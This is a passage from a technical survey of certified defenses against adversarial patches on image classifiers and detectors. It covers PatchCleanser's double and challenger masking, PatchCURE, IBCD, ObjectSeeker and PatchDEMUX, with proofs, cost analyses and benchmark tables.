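With 36 masks, double masking takes about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. The first round accounts for 36 of those 40, so the second adds the equivalent of about four passes per clean image on average, because about three quarters of clean images get the right label under all 36 masks and skip the second round. The overhead is similar for the other networks: time rises from 12.9 to 569.5 ms for ResNet and from 21.7 to 834.8 ms for ResMLP.

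BagCert and PatchGuard need only one pass per image and are much faster. De-randomized smoothing, which needs a pass for every band, takes seven times as long as double masking with 36 masks and certifies less than a quarter as many images. With four masks, double masking takes less than twice as long as PatchGuard and certifies 18 percentage points more of the images.

Reducing the set from 36 masks to four makes the defense 8.5 times faster. Clean accuracy falls by only 1.1 points, but certified accuracy falls by 17.9, because each of the four masks hides almost a third of the image. An intermediate setting may be a better compromise. *PatchCURE* timed two configurations of double masking on a newer card, an RTX A4000. One certified 61.1% of images and took 460.6 ms per image. The other certified 55.1% and took 82.7 ms, which is more than five times faster. The undefended transformer took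 7.5 ms on that card.

*PatchCURE* does not state how many masks these configurations used. The slower one needed 68 times as much arithmetic as the undefended transformer, which suggests more than 36 masks. *PatchCURE*'s ratios therefore can't be compared directly with those from the 2080 Ti.

The first-round passes do not depend on one another, so Xiang and colleagues suggest running them in parallel on several GPUs. With eight, each GPU would handle at most five masks, and the first round could take as little as 84 ms. Processing more images at once on a single GPU helps much less. In *PatchCURE*'s tests, going from one image to 32 at a time raised the undefended transformer's throughput from 113 to 200 images per second, but double masking's only from 2.0 to 2.1, probably because the masked copies of one image already use most of the GPU's capacity.

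For video, Xiang and colleagues propose defending only some of the frames. At 30 frames per second, a 2080 Ti could process about one frame in 21 with 36 masks, or one in three with four masks. The guarantee would cover only the labels of the defended frames, and the system would have to avoid acting on undefended frames alone.

### Challenger masking

In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues describe a second algorithm, challenger masking, whose worst-case number of inference passes grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The first round is the same. If the predictions disagree, the algorithm picks one mask as the candidate and another with a different label as the challenger, then applies both to the image. If the resulting label is the challenger's, it drops the candidate and makes the challenger the new candidate. Otherwise, it drops the challenger. It continues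 until all the remaining masks have the same label.

```
challenger_masking(x, f, M):
    for each i in M:
        label[i] = f(x with mask i)
    c = any mask in M                       # candidate
    while the remaining masks have different labels:
        d = a remaining mask with label[d] ≠ label[c]
        if f(x with masks c and d) = label[d]:
            drop c, then set c = d          # challenger wins
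        else:
            drop d                          # candidate wins
    return label[c]
```

**Claim.** Suppose M is a covering mask set of 36 masks and the base classifier has two-mask correctness on a clean image *x* with label *y*. Then challenger masking returns *y* on every attacked image in A(*x*), using at most 71 inference passes.

**Proof.** As in the proof for double masking, some mask *k* covers the patch, and the prediction is *y* under *k* alone and under *k* with any other mask. Suppose the algorithm compares *k* with a mask *j* whose label is *z* ≠ *y*. The prediction under both masks together is *y*. If *k* is the candidate, this prediction differs from the challenger's label *z*, so the algorithm drops *j*. If *k* is the challenger, the prediction matches the challenger's label *y*, so the algorithm again drops *j*. The algorithm therefore never drops *k*. When the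 loop ends, all the remaining masks, including the candidate, have the same label as *k*, so the algorithm returns *y*.

Each comparison takes one pass and removes one mask. At least one mask always remains, so there are at most 35 comparisons after the 36 first-round passes, or 71 in total. ∎

The limit of 71 passes also holds for images without a certificate, since it does not depend on the labels being right. The next table gives the limits for other mask sets. The third column also gives the number of passes needed to certify an image.

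| Masks | Double masking, no reuse | Double masking, stored predictions | Challenger masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 81 | 45 | 17 |
| 16 | 256 | 136 | 31 |
| 36 | 1,296 | 666 | 71 |

### The same certificates, but more mistakes on clean images

Both algorithms use two-mask correctness as their certification test, so they certify the same images. Their clean accuracy can differ only on images that fail the test. Xiang and colleagues found that challenger masking was faster on clean ImageNet images but slightly less accurate, and chose double masking for their main experiments.

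Unlike double masking, challenger masking can accept a disagreer whose label changes under some second masks. For example, suppose there are four masks, A to D, and a clean picture of a dog. Mask A hides the dog's head, and the classifier predicts "fox". With B, C or D alone, it predicts "dog". Adding B or C to A still gives "fox", but adding D gives "wolf".

Double masking rejects A because "wolf" differs from "fox", and returns the majority label, "dog". If challenger masking starts with A as the candidate, it drops B and C because the prediction with A is "fox", not "dog". It also drops D, because "wolf" is not "dog". Only A remains, so the answer is "fox". If the algorithm had started with D, A would have been the challenger and would have lost, and the answer would have been "dog". On an uncertified image, the answer can therefore depend on the order of the comparisons.

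Together, several masks with the wrong label can also eliminate every mask with the right label. One wrong mask eliminates some of the right masks before losing, and another eliminates the rest, although double masking would have rejected both wrong masks. Challenger masking also ignores how many masks support each label, so a large majority for "dog" offers less protection than it does in double masking.

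Fewer passes do not always mean a faster answer. In the published version of challenger masking, each comparison depends on the result of the previous one, so 35 comparisons take at least 585 ms on a 2080 Ti, however many GPUs are available. Double masking can compute all its two-mask predictions at the same time if there is enough hardware. *PatchCURE* notes that, in general, an algorithm with less arithmetic can still be slower if its steps must run one after another. Challenger masking could be adapted to run in parallel, because its proof holds for any order of comparisons and separate pairs of masks could be compared at the same time.

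### An attacker who wants to cause delay

A certificate guarantees the label but not how long it takes to compute. An attacker could design a patch that causes as many second-round passes as possible. If a car needs the label in time to brake, a late answer may be as harmful as a wrong one. Xiang and colleagues do not examine this attack, and the following analysis is based on the algorithm, not on experiments.

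Forcing the second round is as easy as forcing an alarm from a one-round detector. A long delay requires many disagreers that fail late. The released code always tries the second masks in the same order, ending at the bottom right corner. Suppose the attacker takes a certified image of a dog and puts the patch where only that last mask hides it. In the worst case, the attacker can choose the label the classifier gives to each copy that still shows the patch.

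The attacker could make 18 of the one-mask predictions "fox" and 17 "cat". The last mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, "dog". "Fox" is the majority label, so the 17 "cat" predictions and the "dog" prediction are disagreers. The attacker also makes each "cat" prediction stay "cat" under every second mask except the last, which hides the patch. The defense therefore rejects each "cat" prediction only on its 36th pass, then spends another 36 passes accepting "dog". It returns the right answer after 36 + 18 × 36 = 684 passes. At 16.7 ms each, that is 11.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for a unanimous first round. Reusing stored predictions would reduce the count to 513 passes, or 8.6 seconds.

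A real patch might not be able to control a classifier this precisely. The attacker has to find one set of pixels that produces the required labels on hundreds of masked copies, which is probably harder than producing a single wrong label on most of them. But even partial success would cause a delay, which a certificate does not protect against.

Challenger masking needs at most 71 passes, or about 1.2 seconds, which is less than twice the time for a unanimous first round, so a system with a fixed deadline can plan for it. It saves little time against an ordinary attack in which only one mask produces the right label, because the algorithm must then eliminate all 35 other masks, which takes the full 71 passes.

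A defender could also keep most of double masking's clean accuracy by running it for at most 36 second-round passes, then switching to challenger masking if it had not returned a label. Every certified image would stay certified, because both algorithms return the right label on it. The worst case would be 36 + 36 + 35 = 107 passes. Most clean images would get a label before the switch, since the second round adds only about four passes on average.

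### Other ways to save computation

The savings so far are mostly in the second round, but most of the processing time for clean images is in the first. With only one mask per copy, none of the 36 copies is redundant, so the defense cannot safely skip any.

Two-mask correctness allows a shorter first round, although Xiang and colleagues do not propose one. The defender divides the 36 masks into 18 pairs and applies each pair to a separate copy of the image. At least one copy hides the patch, and if the image is certified, the classifier labels that copy correctly. So if all 18 labels agree, they are correct, and the defense can stop. If they disagree, it runs double masking as usual.

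This shortcut keeps every certificate, and a clean image with a certificate needs only 18 passes. With about 62% of ImageNet images certified, the average would be about 32 passes, not counting the second round, even if every other image needed all 36 first-round passes on top of the 18. The shortcut could slightly change clean accuracy on images without a certificate and would need testing.

With a vision transformer, the defense can also leave out the image blocks that a mask hides completely, since they contain no information about the picture. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* found that transformers made certification more efficient for a defense that hides most of the image. Double masking hides much less: each standard mask completely hides 9 to 16 of the transformer's 196 blocks, or 11 on average. Leaving these out would save only about 6% of the work in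 the first round. The proof would still hold, because the shortened transformer is another base classifier, but the defender would have to certify the test images again.

Reusing computation between masked copies could save more, because they share most of their pixels. In a convolutional network, early features far from the mask are identical in every copy, so the defense could compute them once without changing any prediction. The shared area shrinks with each layer as receptive fields grow. A standard transformer allows almost no exact reuse, because its first attention layer combines information from the whole image. *PatchCURE* reuses more of the network by restricting the receptive fields of the early layers and applying the masks to their output.

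## PatchCURE: masking inside the network to save computation (2023–2024)

A team from Princeton, Qualcomm and Columbia posted *PatchCURE* in October 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. The method saves computation by moving the masks inside the network. The first layers (the front) process the image once. Double masking then blanks out parts of their output, the feature map, and only the remaining layers (the rear) run again for each mask.

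This works only if the patch still affects just a small area when the masks are applied. In an ordinary vision transformer, a patch that touches one block can change the features of every block in the next layer, as the team's *PatchCURE* talk illustrates. A mask over part of the feature map would then leave corrupted features uncovered.

### How far a patch can reach

In one dimension, feature number *i* depends on the *r* pixels from *is* to *is* + *r* − 1, where *r* is the width of the receptive field and *s* is the distance between the receptive fields of neighboring features. A patch of width *p* that starts at pixel *a* overlaps them exactly when

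*a* − *r* + 1 ≤ *is* ≤ *a* + *p* − 1.

This range contains *p* + *r* − 1 whole numbers, so the patch can reach at most

⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

features, all next to each other. On a two-dimensional image the formula applies to each axis. In ResNet-50, *r* is 483 and *s* is 32 at the last layer, so a 32-pixel patch could reach 17 features in a row. The final feature map is only seven features wide, and the patch can corrupt all of it. BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, has *r* = 17 and *s* = 8. There the same patch reaches at most 6 of 26 features per axis.

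For the transformer, *PatchCURE* introduces local attention. It divides the 14 × 14 grid of blocks into groups, and in the front layers blocks exchange information only within their group. All the blocks in a group share one receptive field, so the formula is applied to groups, with *r* and *s* both equal to the group's width. If the groups are 32 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch overlaps at most ⌈63/32⌉ = 2 of them per axis.

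The covering rule from pixel masks then gives the size of the feature masks. With the default mask stride of one group, each mask is exactly as wide as the stretch a patch can reach. The table gives the mask sizes for the three groupings the team tested, named by their height and width in blocks.

| Grouping | Pixels per group | Blocks a 32-pixel patch can reach | Masks | Hidden by one mask | Most hidden by two |
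|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 | 36 | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 14 × 3 | 12 | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 | 14 × 4 | 6 | 28.6% | 57.1% |

The 14 × 1 and 14 × 2 groups are columns. They need few masks, but each mask hides a strip the full height of the picture.

### Why the proof carries over

Write *g* for the front and *h* for the rear, so that the base classifier is *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)).

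**Claim.** Let M be a set of feature masks such that, for every permitted patch position, at least one mask hides all the features the patch can affect. If *h* labels *g*(*x*) correctly under every pair of masks from M, then double masking on the feature map returns the true label for every attacked image *x*′ in A(*x*).

**Proof.** The feature maps *g*(*x*) and *g*(*x*′) differ only in features that the patch can reach, and some mask *k* hides all of those. With *k* applied the two maps are identical, so the proof for pixels applies unchanged, with *g*(*x*) in place of the image and *h* in place of the base classifier. ∎

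The certificate also covers a slightly stronger attacker who can set the corrupted features to any values. A real patch can only produce values that the front layers can compute from pixels.

The proof fails if anything in the front carries information between groups. A vision transformer has a classification token, an extra feature vector that gathers information from every block. If the groups shared one token, it would spread the patch's influence across the image, so each group needs its own copy. The 2 × 2 grouping has 49 groups, so the front handles 245 vectors instead of 197, which probably explains why this version needs 20% more arithmetic than the ordinary transformer.

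### The cost of a prediction

Let α be the front's share of the network's computation and *n* the number of masks. If the front costs about as much as the layers it replaces, the first round costs

*T* = α + (1 − α)*n*

times as much as one undefended pass. Each disagreer adds up to *n* more runs of the rear. With *d* disagreers per image on average, the total is α + (1 − α)*n*(1 + *d*).

With the 14 × 2 grouping and the masks applied after nine of the transformer's twelve layers, α = 0.75 and *n* = 6. The first round takes 0.75 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25 passes, compared with six for masks on the pixels. *PatchCURE* gives 48.8 billion operations per image for this setting and 17.6 billion for the undefended transformer, a ratio of 2.8. The formula matches that ratio if about one disagreer occurs for every three images.

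The same reasoning may explain why the pixel-masking configuration needed 68 times as much computation as the undefended model. The team's pseudocode runs all the second masks for a disagreer before comparing their labels. With 36 masks and an average of 0.9 disagreers per image, that would take about 68 passes, so the configuration did not necessarily use a larger mask set.

If the network runs a fraction α of its computation only once, before masking, the split reduces total computation by a factor of less than 1/(1 − α), regardless of the number of masks. For example, running nine of twelve layers once reduces it by less than a factor of four. To get close to the speed of an undefended network, the defender has to leave very little computation after the split.

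At that extreme, the front contains all twelve attention layers. The rear only averages the visible features and applies one linear layer, which takes less than a million multiplications. The result is a small-receptive-field defense like PatchGuard, but its decision rule is double masking. An attacker also loses most of the opportunity to cause delay, because even 1,296 runs of this rear add only about 5% to the arithmetic.

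At the other extreme, PatchCleanser has an empty front. Each "feature" is a pixel, so *r* and *s* are both 1 and a patch of width *p* affects exactly *p* features. The *PatchCURE* talk fits about a dozen earlier defenses into the same scheme. De-randomized smoothing, for instance, has bands of pixels at the front, a majority vote as its rule, and no rear.

### Results on ImageNet

The team started from a ViT-B transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder and fine-tuned each version with random masks on the feature map at the chosen layer. The patch covers 2% of the image, and all speeds are for clean images processed four at a time on an RTX A4000.

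| Defense | Layers before the masks | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, robust setting | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 0 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| *PatchCURE*, 2 × 2 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 1 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 2 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
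| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 2 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 2 | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 2 | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 2 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| *PatchCURE*, 14 × 1 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| *PatchCURE*, 2 × 2 | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchGuard | – | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

The fastest version processes almost as many images per second as the undefended transformer, though the gap is larger for a single image, which takes 10.3 ms instead of 7.5 ms. It processes about 90 times as many images per second as PatchCleanser's robust setting, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower and its certified accuracy is 16.9 points lower.

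Most of the lost certified accuracy in the 14 × 2 family comes from the shape of the masks. With masks on the pixels, changing from 36 squares to 6 strips lowers it from 61.6% to 47.8%. Moving the strips behind all twelve layers lowers it by only another 3.6 points. In the 2 × 2 family the masks stay small, and the loss comes from the front of the network, where blocks that can only use information from their nearest neighbors produce poor features. Even without a defense, the transformer with 2 × 2 groups throughout reaches only 72.7% accuracy.

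Double masking keeps its advantage over PatchGuard when both use the newer network. On the same 14 × 2 transformer, PatchGuard certified 23.1% of images, compared with 44.2% for double masking at nearly the same speed. Versions built on BagNet were slower than the fast transformer versions and certified between 34.9% and 44.1%.

The case for splitting the network is weaker in the middle of the range. PatchCleanser's fast setting certifies more images than the 14 × 1 version with masks on the pixels, and it runs faster. PatchCleanser's original four-mask configuration took 4.7 times as long as the undefended network and certified 44.3% of images. *PatchCURE* with six layers before the strips takes 4.3 times as long for a single image and certifies 47.5%, though its clean accuracy is about a point lower. The two tests used different graphics cards and pretraining data, so the three-point gap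 is modest evidence for the split, which matters most at speeds that pixel masks cannot reach.

In the later MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues tested a middle setting missing from the original table, with the masks placed after six layers of the 14 × 1 version. It certified 53.4% of images with 81.4% clean accuracy. That is almost as many certified images as with 14 × 1 masks on the pixels, but the first round needs only 6.5 passes instead of 12, according to the formula for computation.

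Strips lower certified accuracy more on small images. For CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 × 224, *PatchCURE* reports 86.5% certified accuracy for pixel masks and 70.3% for 14 × 2 strips after six layers. On the SVHN house numbers, where a strip can easily hide a whole digit, the strip version certified 33.8%, while the original PatchCleanser transformer had certified 71.7% against a slightly larger patch.

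The fast front also works with a detection rule, one-mask agreement. Under this rule, the 14 × 2 version with all layers in front certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 197 images per second, while the ordinary transformer certified 74.3% at 2.5 images per second.

### Mask stride, larger patches and two patches

Increasing the mask stride saves computation in feature space as it does on pixels. The team varied it for the 14 × 1 version with three layers in front, and found that fewer masks raised the speed and lowered both accuracies. The covering rule shows how coarse the choice is with only 14 columns:

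| Stride in columns | Mask width | Masks | Most columns hidden by two | First-round cost in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 6 of 14 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 of 14 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 of 14 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 12 of 14 | 2.5 |

Larger patches hurt the fast versions more than they hurt PatchCleanser, and they hurt the 14 × 2 version most. A 66-pixel patch can reach four of that version's seven column groups, so each mask must be four groups wide. Two such masks can hide the entire feature map, and the rear of the network then returns the same label for every image. Because ImageNet's thousand classes are equally common, at most 0.1% of images could be certified. The 2 × 2 version avoids this for the same patch because its masks are square, and two of them always leave part of the feature map visible.

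For two patches, the defender replaces each mask with a pair of masks, one for each patch. An image is certified only if the model gives the right label under every combination of four masks. The 2 × 2 version has 36 masks, which make 82,251 combinations. With all twelve layers in front, this version certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32 × 32 patches, compared with 46.8% against one. Clean accuracy was 72.0%. The speed barely changed because the extra runs involve only the tiny rear.

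Zhou and colleagues write that the 2 × 2 and 14 × 2 versions cannot handle two patches because the masks would hide every feature. That is true of the 14 × 2 version, where four masks, each hiding two groups, can hide all seven. But in the 2 × 2 version, four masks hide at most 64 of the 196 blocks, so their explanation gives no reason to doubt the 34.9%.

### Speed in exchange for the choice of classifier

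PatchCleanser works with a trained classifier as it is, even one the defender can only query. *PatchCURE* requires the defender to have access to the layers, replace the front of the network with a version that has small receptive fields, and retrain. The transformer can start from ordinary pretrained weights, but *PatchCURE* trains its BagNet versions from scratch. Each masking point also needs its own fine-tuned network, so an operator cannot move the masks to another layer when the load changes. *PatchCURE* provides trained weights, which spare others this work if they want to classify ImageNet photographs.

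As long as the front layers have small receptive fields, the guarantee still holds for any choice of later layers. A defender can therefore keep the later layers' architecture, but not their trained weights.

*PatchCURE* argues that this is acceptable because the strongest earlier defenses need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended network, which makes them impractical to deploy. Hardware that can run the ordinary transformer can also run the fastest *PatchCURE* version, and a developer who can accept slower inference can move the masks to an earlier layer to recover some accuracy.

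Video at 30 frames per second allows about 33 ms per frame. On the A4000, *PatchCURE* with six layers before the strips takes 32.4 ms on average, while even PatchCleanser's fast setting takes more than twice the limit. PatchCURE can therefore process every frame and certifies 47.5% of ImageNet images, while PatchCleanser can process only every third frame but certifies 55.1%. PatchCURE is probably worth the retraining for a system that must act on each frame, but it isn't for one that sorts uploaded photographs overnight. The A4000 is a workstation card, and the team left tests on the smaller chips found in cameras and other devices to future work.

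Another way to use extra time is to run a larger network. ViT-Large with all 24 layers in front runs at 58.0 images per second and certifies 47.7%, within 1.5 points of ViT-B with nine of its twelve layers in front at the same speed. But ViT-Large needs more than twice the memory.

### Little later work builds on the design

Researchers who extended double masking to new tasks have mostly kept the masks on the pixels. Jacob and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *PatchCURE*, needed a separate yes-or-no classifier for each kind of object in a picture. One off-the-shelf network can provide all of these classifiers with pixel masks, while a defense that restricts the architecture may need a separate network for each.

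In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted double masking to networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They credit *PatchCURE* with making the trade-off between robustness and speed adjustable, but they mask the camera images so that their defense works with different control networks. Saxena and colleagues also cite *PatchCURE*'s efficiency and use unmodified pixel masks on road signs.

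MRCert is the main exception, since Zhou and colleagues built it on *PatchCURE*'s code and one of its transformers. They describe the code as tightly coupled to *PatchCURE*'s customized networks and leave support for more kinds of classifiers to future work.

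## Several patches, unknown sizes and other kinds of output (2022–2025)

The proof of double masking requires only a set of masks in which at least one hides everything the attacker changed, so the patch does not have to be a single square. A defender who expects a different kind of attack can replace the mask set and keep the algorithm and the proof.

### Any rectangle covering 1% of the image

One percent of a 224 × 224 image is 501 pixels. An attacker could use them for a 22 × 22 square, a strip two pixels high across the whole picture, or thousands of other rectangles. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues show that six rectangles are enough to cover them all:

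| Patch height | Greatest possible width | Rectangle that covers it (height × width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85–224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

For example, a patch six pixels high can be at most 501 / 6 ≈ 83 pixels wide. Patches 7 to 12 pixels high must be narrower, so a 12 × 83 rectangle covers every patch in that row.

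The defender generates a covering mask set for each of the six rectangles and combines the sets into one. Certification then checks every pair of masks, including pairs of different shapes. With a budget of six masks per axis for each rectangle, the covering formulas give 156 masks, with six for each of the two full-length strips and 36 for each of the other four rectangles. Certifying an image then takes 12,246 inference passes instead of 666.

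Xiang and colleagues tested this defense with the vision transformer on 500 random ImageNet images. Certified robust accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square. With 500 images, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. The long masks probably cause much of it, since by the same formulas two masks for full-length strips can hide 36.6% of the picture, while two masks for a 22 × 22 square hide at most 12.1%.

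Clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a larger mask set makes the defense less likely to return a wrong minority label from the first round of masking, because that label has to stay the same under more second masks.

The guarantee also covers any shape that fits inside one of the six rectangles, such as a small disc. It does not cover every shape with an area of 501 pixels, because some, such as a long diagonal strip, fit inside none of the rectangles.

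### Two patches need sets of four masks

Against two patches, the defender uses pairs of masks, as in the *PatchCURE* test. Suppose masks *a* and *b* hide the two patches. The proof requires the classifier to give the right label with *a* and *b* applied, and also when the second round adds any other pair, *c* and *d*. The attacker chooses where the patches go, so *a* and *b* could be any two masks in the set, and certification has to check every combination of four masks.

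Some of these combinations repeat a mask, so they hide the same pixels as a smaller set. With 36 masks, there are 36 single masks, 630 pairs, 7,140 sets of three and 58,905 sets of four, or 66,711 in total. The 82,251 combinations mentioned for *PatchCURE* count those with repeated masks separately. At about 4 ms per pass, certifying one image takes more than four minutes. A defense against three patches would need sets of up to six masks, of which there are about 2.4 million.

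Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, and 63.2% against a single 2% patch, which gives the attacker the same number of pixels. Two patches are harder to defend against because four masks for 22 × 22 patches can hide 24.1% of the image, while two masks for a 32 × 32 patch hide at most 16.3%. Inference is also slower. Even when all the first-round predictions agree, the defense has to check 666 combinations of one or two masks, which would take about 11 seconds on the graphics card Xiang and colleagues used for timing.

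### Estimating the patch size from the image

All these mask sets require an upper limit on the patch size, and a cautious limit lowers certified accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to avoid this loss by estimating the size separately for each image. Their method, IBCD, assumes only that the patch covers at most a quarter of the picture. It works as follows:

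1. Classify the unmasked image, then apply masks large enough for the largest permitted patch. If every masked prediction matches the unmasked one, treat the image as clean.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the unmasked one and add every second mask of the same size. If the label never changes, record it as the true label.
3. Repeat the test with smaller and smaller masks for as long as some mask still gives the true label under every second mask.
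4. When no mask passes, or one passes with a different label, take the previous mask size as the estimate of the patch size.
5. Run an existing certified defense, such as double masking, with that estimate.

After a mask passes, IBCD only tries smaller masks that overlap it, which roughly halves the number of search steps.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues calculated the last column from the average estimate for each patch size.

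| True patch side | Average estimate | Certified with the true size | Certified with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 70 | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 90 | 131 | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| 110 | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% |

The estimates are 21 to 41 pixels too large. A defender who skipped the search and always prepared for a 110-pixel patch would certify 22.0% of images for any true patch size up to that limit. IBCD does clearly better only for the two smallest patches. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the transformer's clean accuracy was close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so those results are not informative.

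The larger problem is that the attacker can influence the estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the search finds a safe size, but their proof and experiments both assume that the classifier makes a mistake whenever any pixel of the patch is visible. They call such a patch the strongest possible, which it would be against an undefended classifier. But it also lets the search detect its full size, so an attacker who knows how IBCD works has no reason to use it.

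Suppose the patch is 64 pixels wide, and the attacker designs it so that the classifier gives the right label whenever a 45-pixel search mask hides its center. The search accepts 45-pixel masks and may return 45 as its estimate. With six masks per axis, double masking then uses masks 74 pixels wide, placed every 30 pixels. These completely hide a 64-pixel patch at only 11 of every 30 starting positions on each axis. If the attacker chooses one of the others, every masked copy shows part of the patch, and the proof does not rule out the classifier giving all of them the same wrong label.

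Such a patch may be hard to find, because some 74-pixel mask contains the 45-pixel mask that made the patch harmless. The larger mask hides even more of the patch, so a real classifier would probably still label the image correctly. But a certificate has to hold for every patch, and this one holds only if attackers behave as the proof assumes.

A defender can keep the guarantee by using the largest masks throughout. If the classifier has two-mask correctness with those masks, ordinary double masking returns the right label for every patch up to a quarter of the image, so switching to smaller masks afterwards adds no protection. In the PatchCleanser tests, double masking with the largest masks certified 20.5% of ImageNet images.

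### Object detection with masks that need no patch size

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object in a picture. Jacob and colleagues note in the PatchDEMUX paper that certified robustness is harder to define for object detection and for segmentation, which labels every pixel. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches that make a detector miss an object, using masks that do not depend on the patch's size or shape.

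ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, once with each side masked, which makes 120 masked images. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masked images does not contain the patch. The defense keeps all the boxes from the unmasked image. It discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of that box's area lies inside an unmasked-image box with the same label, and merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily.

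One round of masks is enough here because a detector outputs a list of boxes. A classifier has to choose one label from conflicting predictions, but a detector can keep a box found under a single mask even if it finds nothing there in the other masked images. The certificate therefore guarantees that, for a particular object, the output always includes a box with the right label that overlaps the object, but it does not prevent an attacker from adding false boxes. In the main tests any overlap counts, so the box may cover only a small part of the object.

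The masks stay the same for every patch, but certification still requires a stated patch size. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a defense against an attacker with unknown and unlimited abilities. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, they certified 68.0% of objects against a square patch covering 1% of the image and placed far from the object, but only 22.5% when the patch could overlap the object.

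### Images with several labels

A multi-label classifier gives a yes-or-no answer for each class, so one photograph can receive the labels "dog", "bicycle" and "person". A patch can make it miss a class that is present or report one that is absent. *WIP*, a February 2024 workshop paper by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, treated each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and applied double masking to each one. PatchDEMUX (2025) generalized this method to work with other certified defenses in place of double masking.

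If the answer for a class is right under every pair of masks, the double-masking theorem guarantees that answer under attack. Counting the certified classes gives limits on the damage a patch can do to the whole image:

- TP is the number of classes that are present and certified.
- FN is the number that are present but not certified, which the attacker might hide.
- FP is the number that are absent but not certified, which the attacker might add.

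Recall, the share of present classes that the classifier reports, is then at least TP / (TP + FN). Precision, the share of reported classes that are present, is at least TP / (TP + FP). Suppose a photograph shows three of 80 classes, and the defense certifies two of those three and 74 of the 77 absent classes. Recall is at least 2/3, and precision is at least 2/5. A few uncertified absent classes can lower the precision bound sharply because most images contain few of the possible classes.

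### Using the fact that one patch has one location

These bounds assume that the attacker can cause an error in every uncertified class at once, which may be impossible with a single patch. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people only to a patch near the top. No class is certified, so the basic recall bound is zero. But a patch in any one position can cause errors in at most two of the three classes, so recall is at least 1/3.

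To calculate this improved bound, the defender makes a table of two-mask predictions for each class. For every mask *m*, let *V*(*m*) be the number of present classes whose table has an error in row *m*. The attacker can hide at most

max over *m* in M of *V*(*m*)

classes. If mask *k* covers the patch, only classes with an error in row *k* are at risk, so at most *V*(*k*) can be wrong. The same calculation for absent classes limits how many the attacker can add. It requires no further inference passes and leaves the defense itself unchanged, but it applies only to a single patch.

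Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX with a vision transformer and 36 masks against a patch covering 2% of the image. They used MSCOCO, which has 80 classes of everyday objects, and Pascal VOC. The table gives average precision, which summarizes precision over a range of recall levels, here from 25% upward. For the certified columns, they calculated average precision from the guaranteed precision and recall.

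| Dataset | Undefended | Defended, no attack | Certified | Certified, location-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| Pascal VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 54.9% | 56.0% |

Location-aware certification helps most on MSCOCO, where the basic bounds are weaker. At 50% certified recall, it raises guaranteed precision from 51.0% to 56.0%. The figures in the last column are conservative because they combine the worst patch position for missed classes with the worst for added ones, and a single patch may not be able to do both. If the attacker only tries to add classes, the MSCOCO figure rises to 49.5%. Without Greedy Cutout, which trains the model on masked images, the location-aware figure on MSCOCO drops to 38.0%.

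### Small objects and the cost in passes

Double masking can miss small objects even without an attack. In the workshop tests on MSCOCO, which used a ResNet-based classifier at a fixed confidence threshold, it lowered recall from 79.2% to 61.8% and raised precision from 88.1% to 92.7%. Jacob and colleagues suspected that masks were hiding small objects, which is likely given how the algorithm works. If one mask hides a toaster completely, the answer usually stays "absent" under every second mask, and double masking accepts that answer even if the toaster is visible under the other 35 masks. The same rule can remove a false report that depends on one small detail, which would explain the higher precision.

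Certified performance varies greatly between classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the certified precision-recall score was 0.858 for people and 0.013 for toasters. The undefended classifier already did poorly on toasters, scoring 0.333, but the certified score was only about 4% of that.

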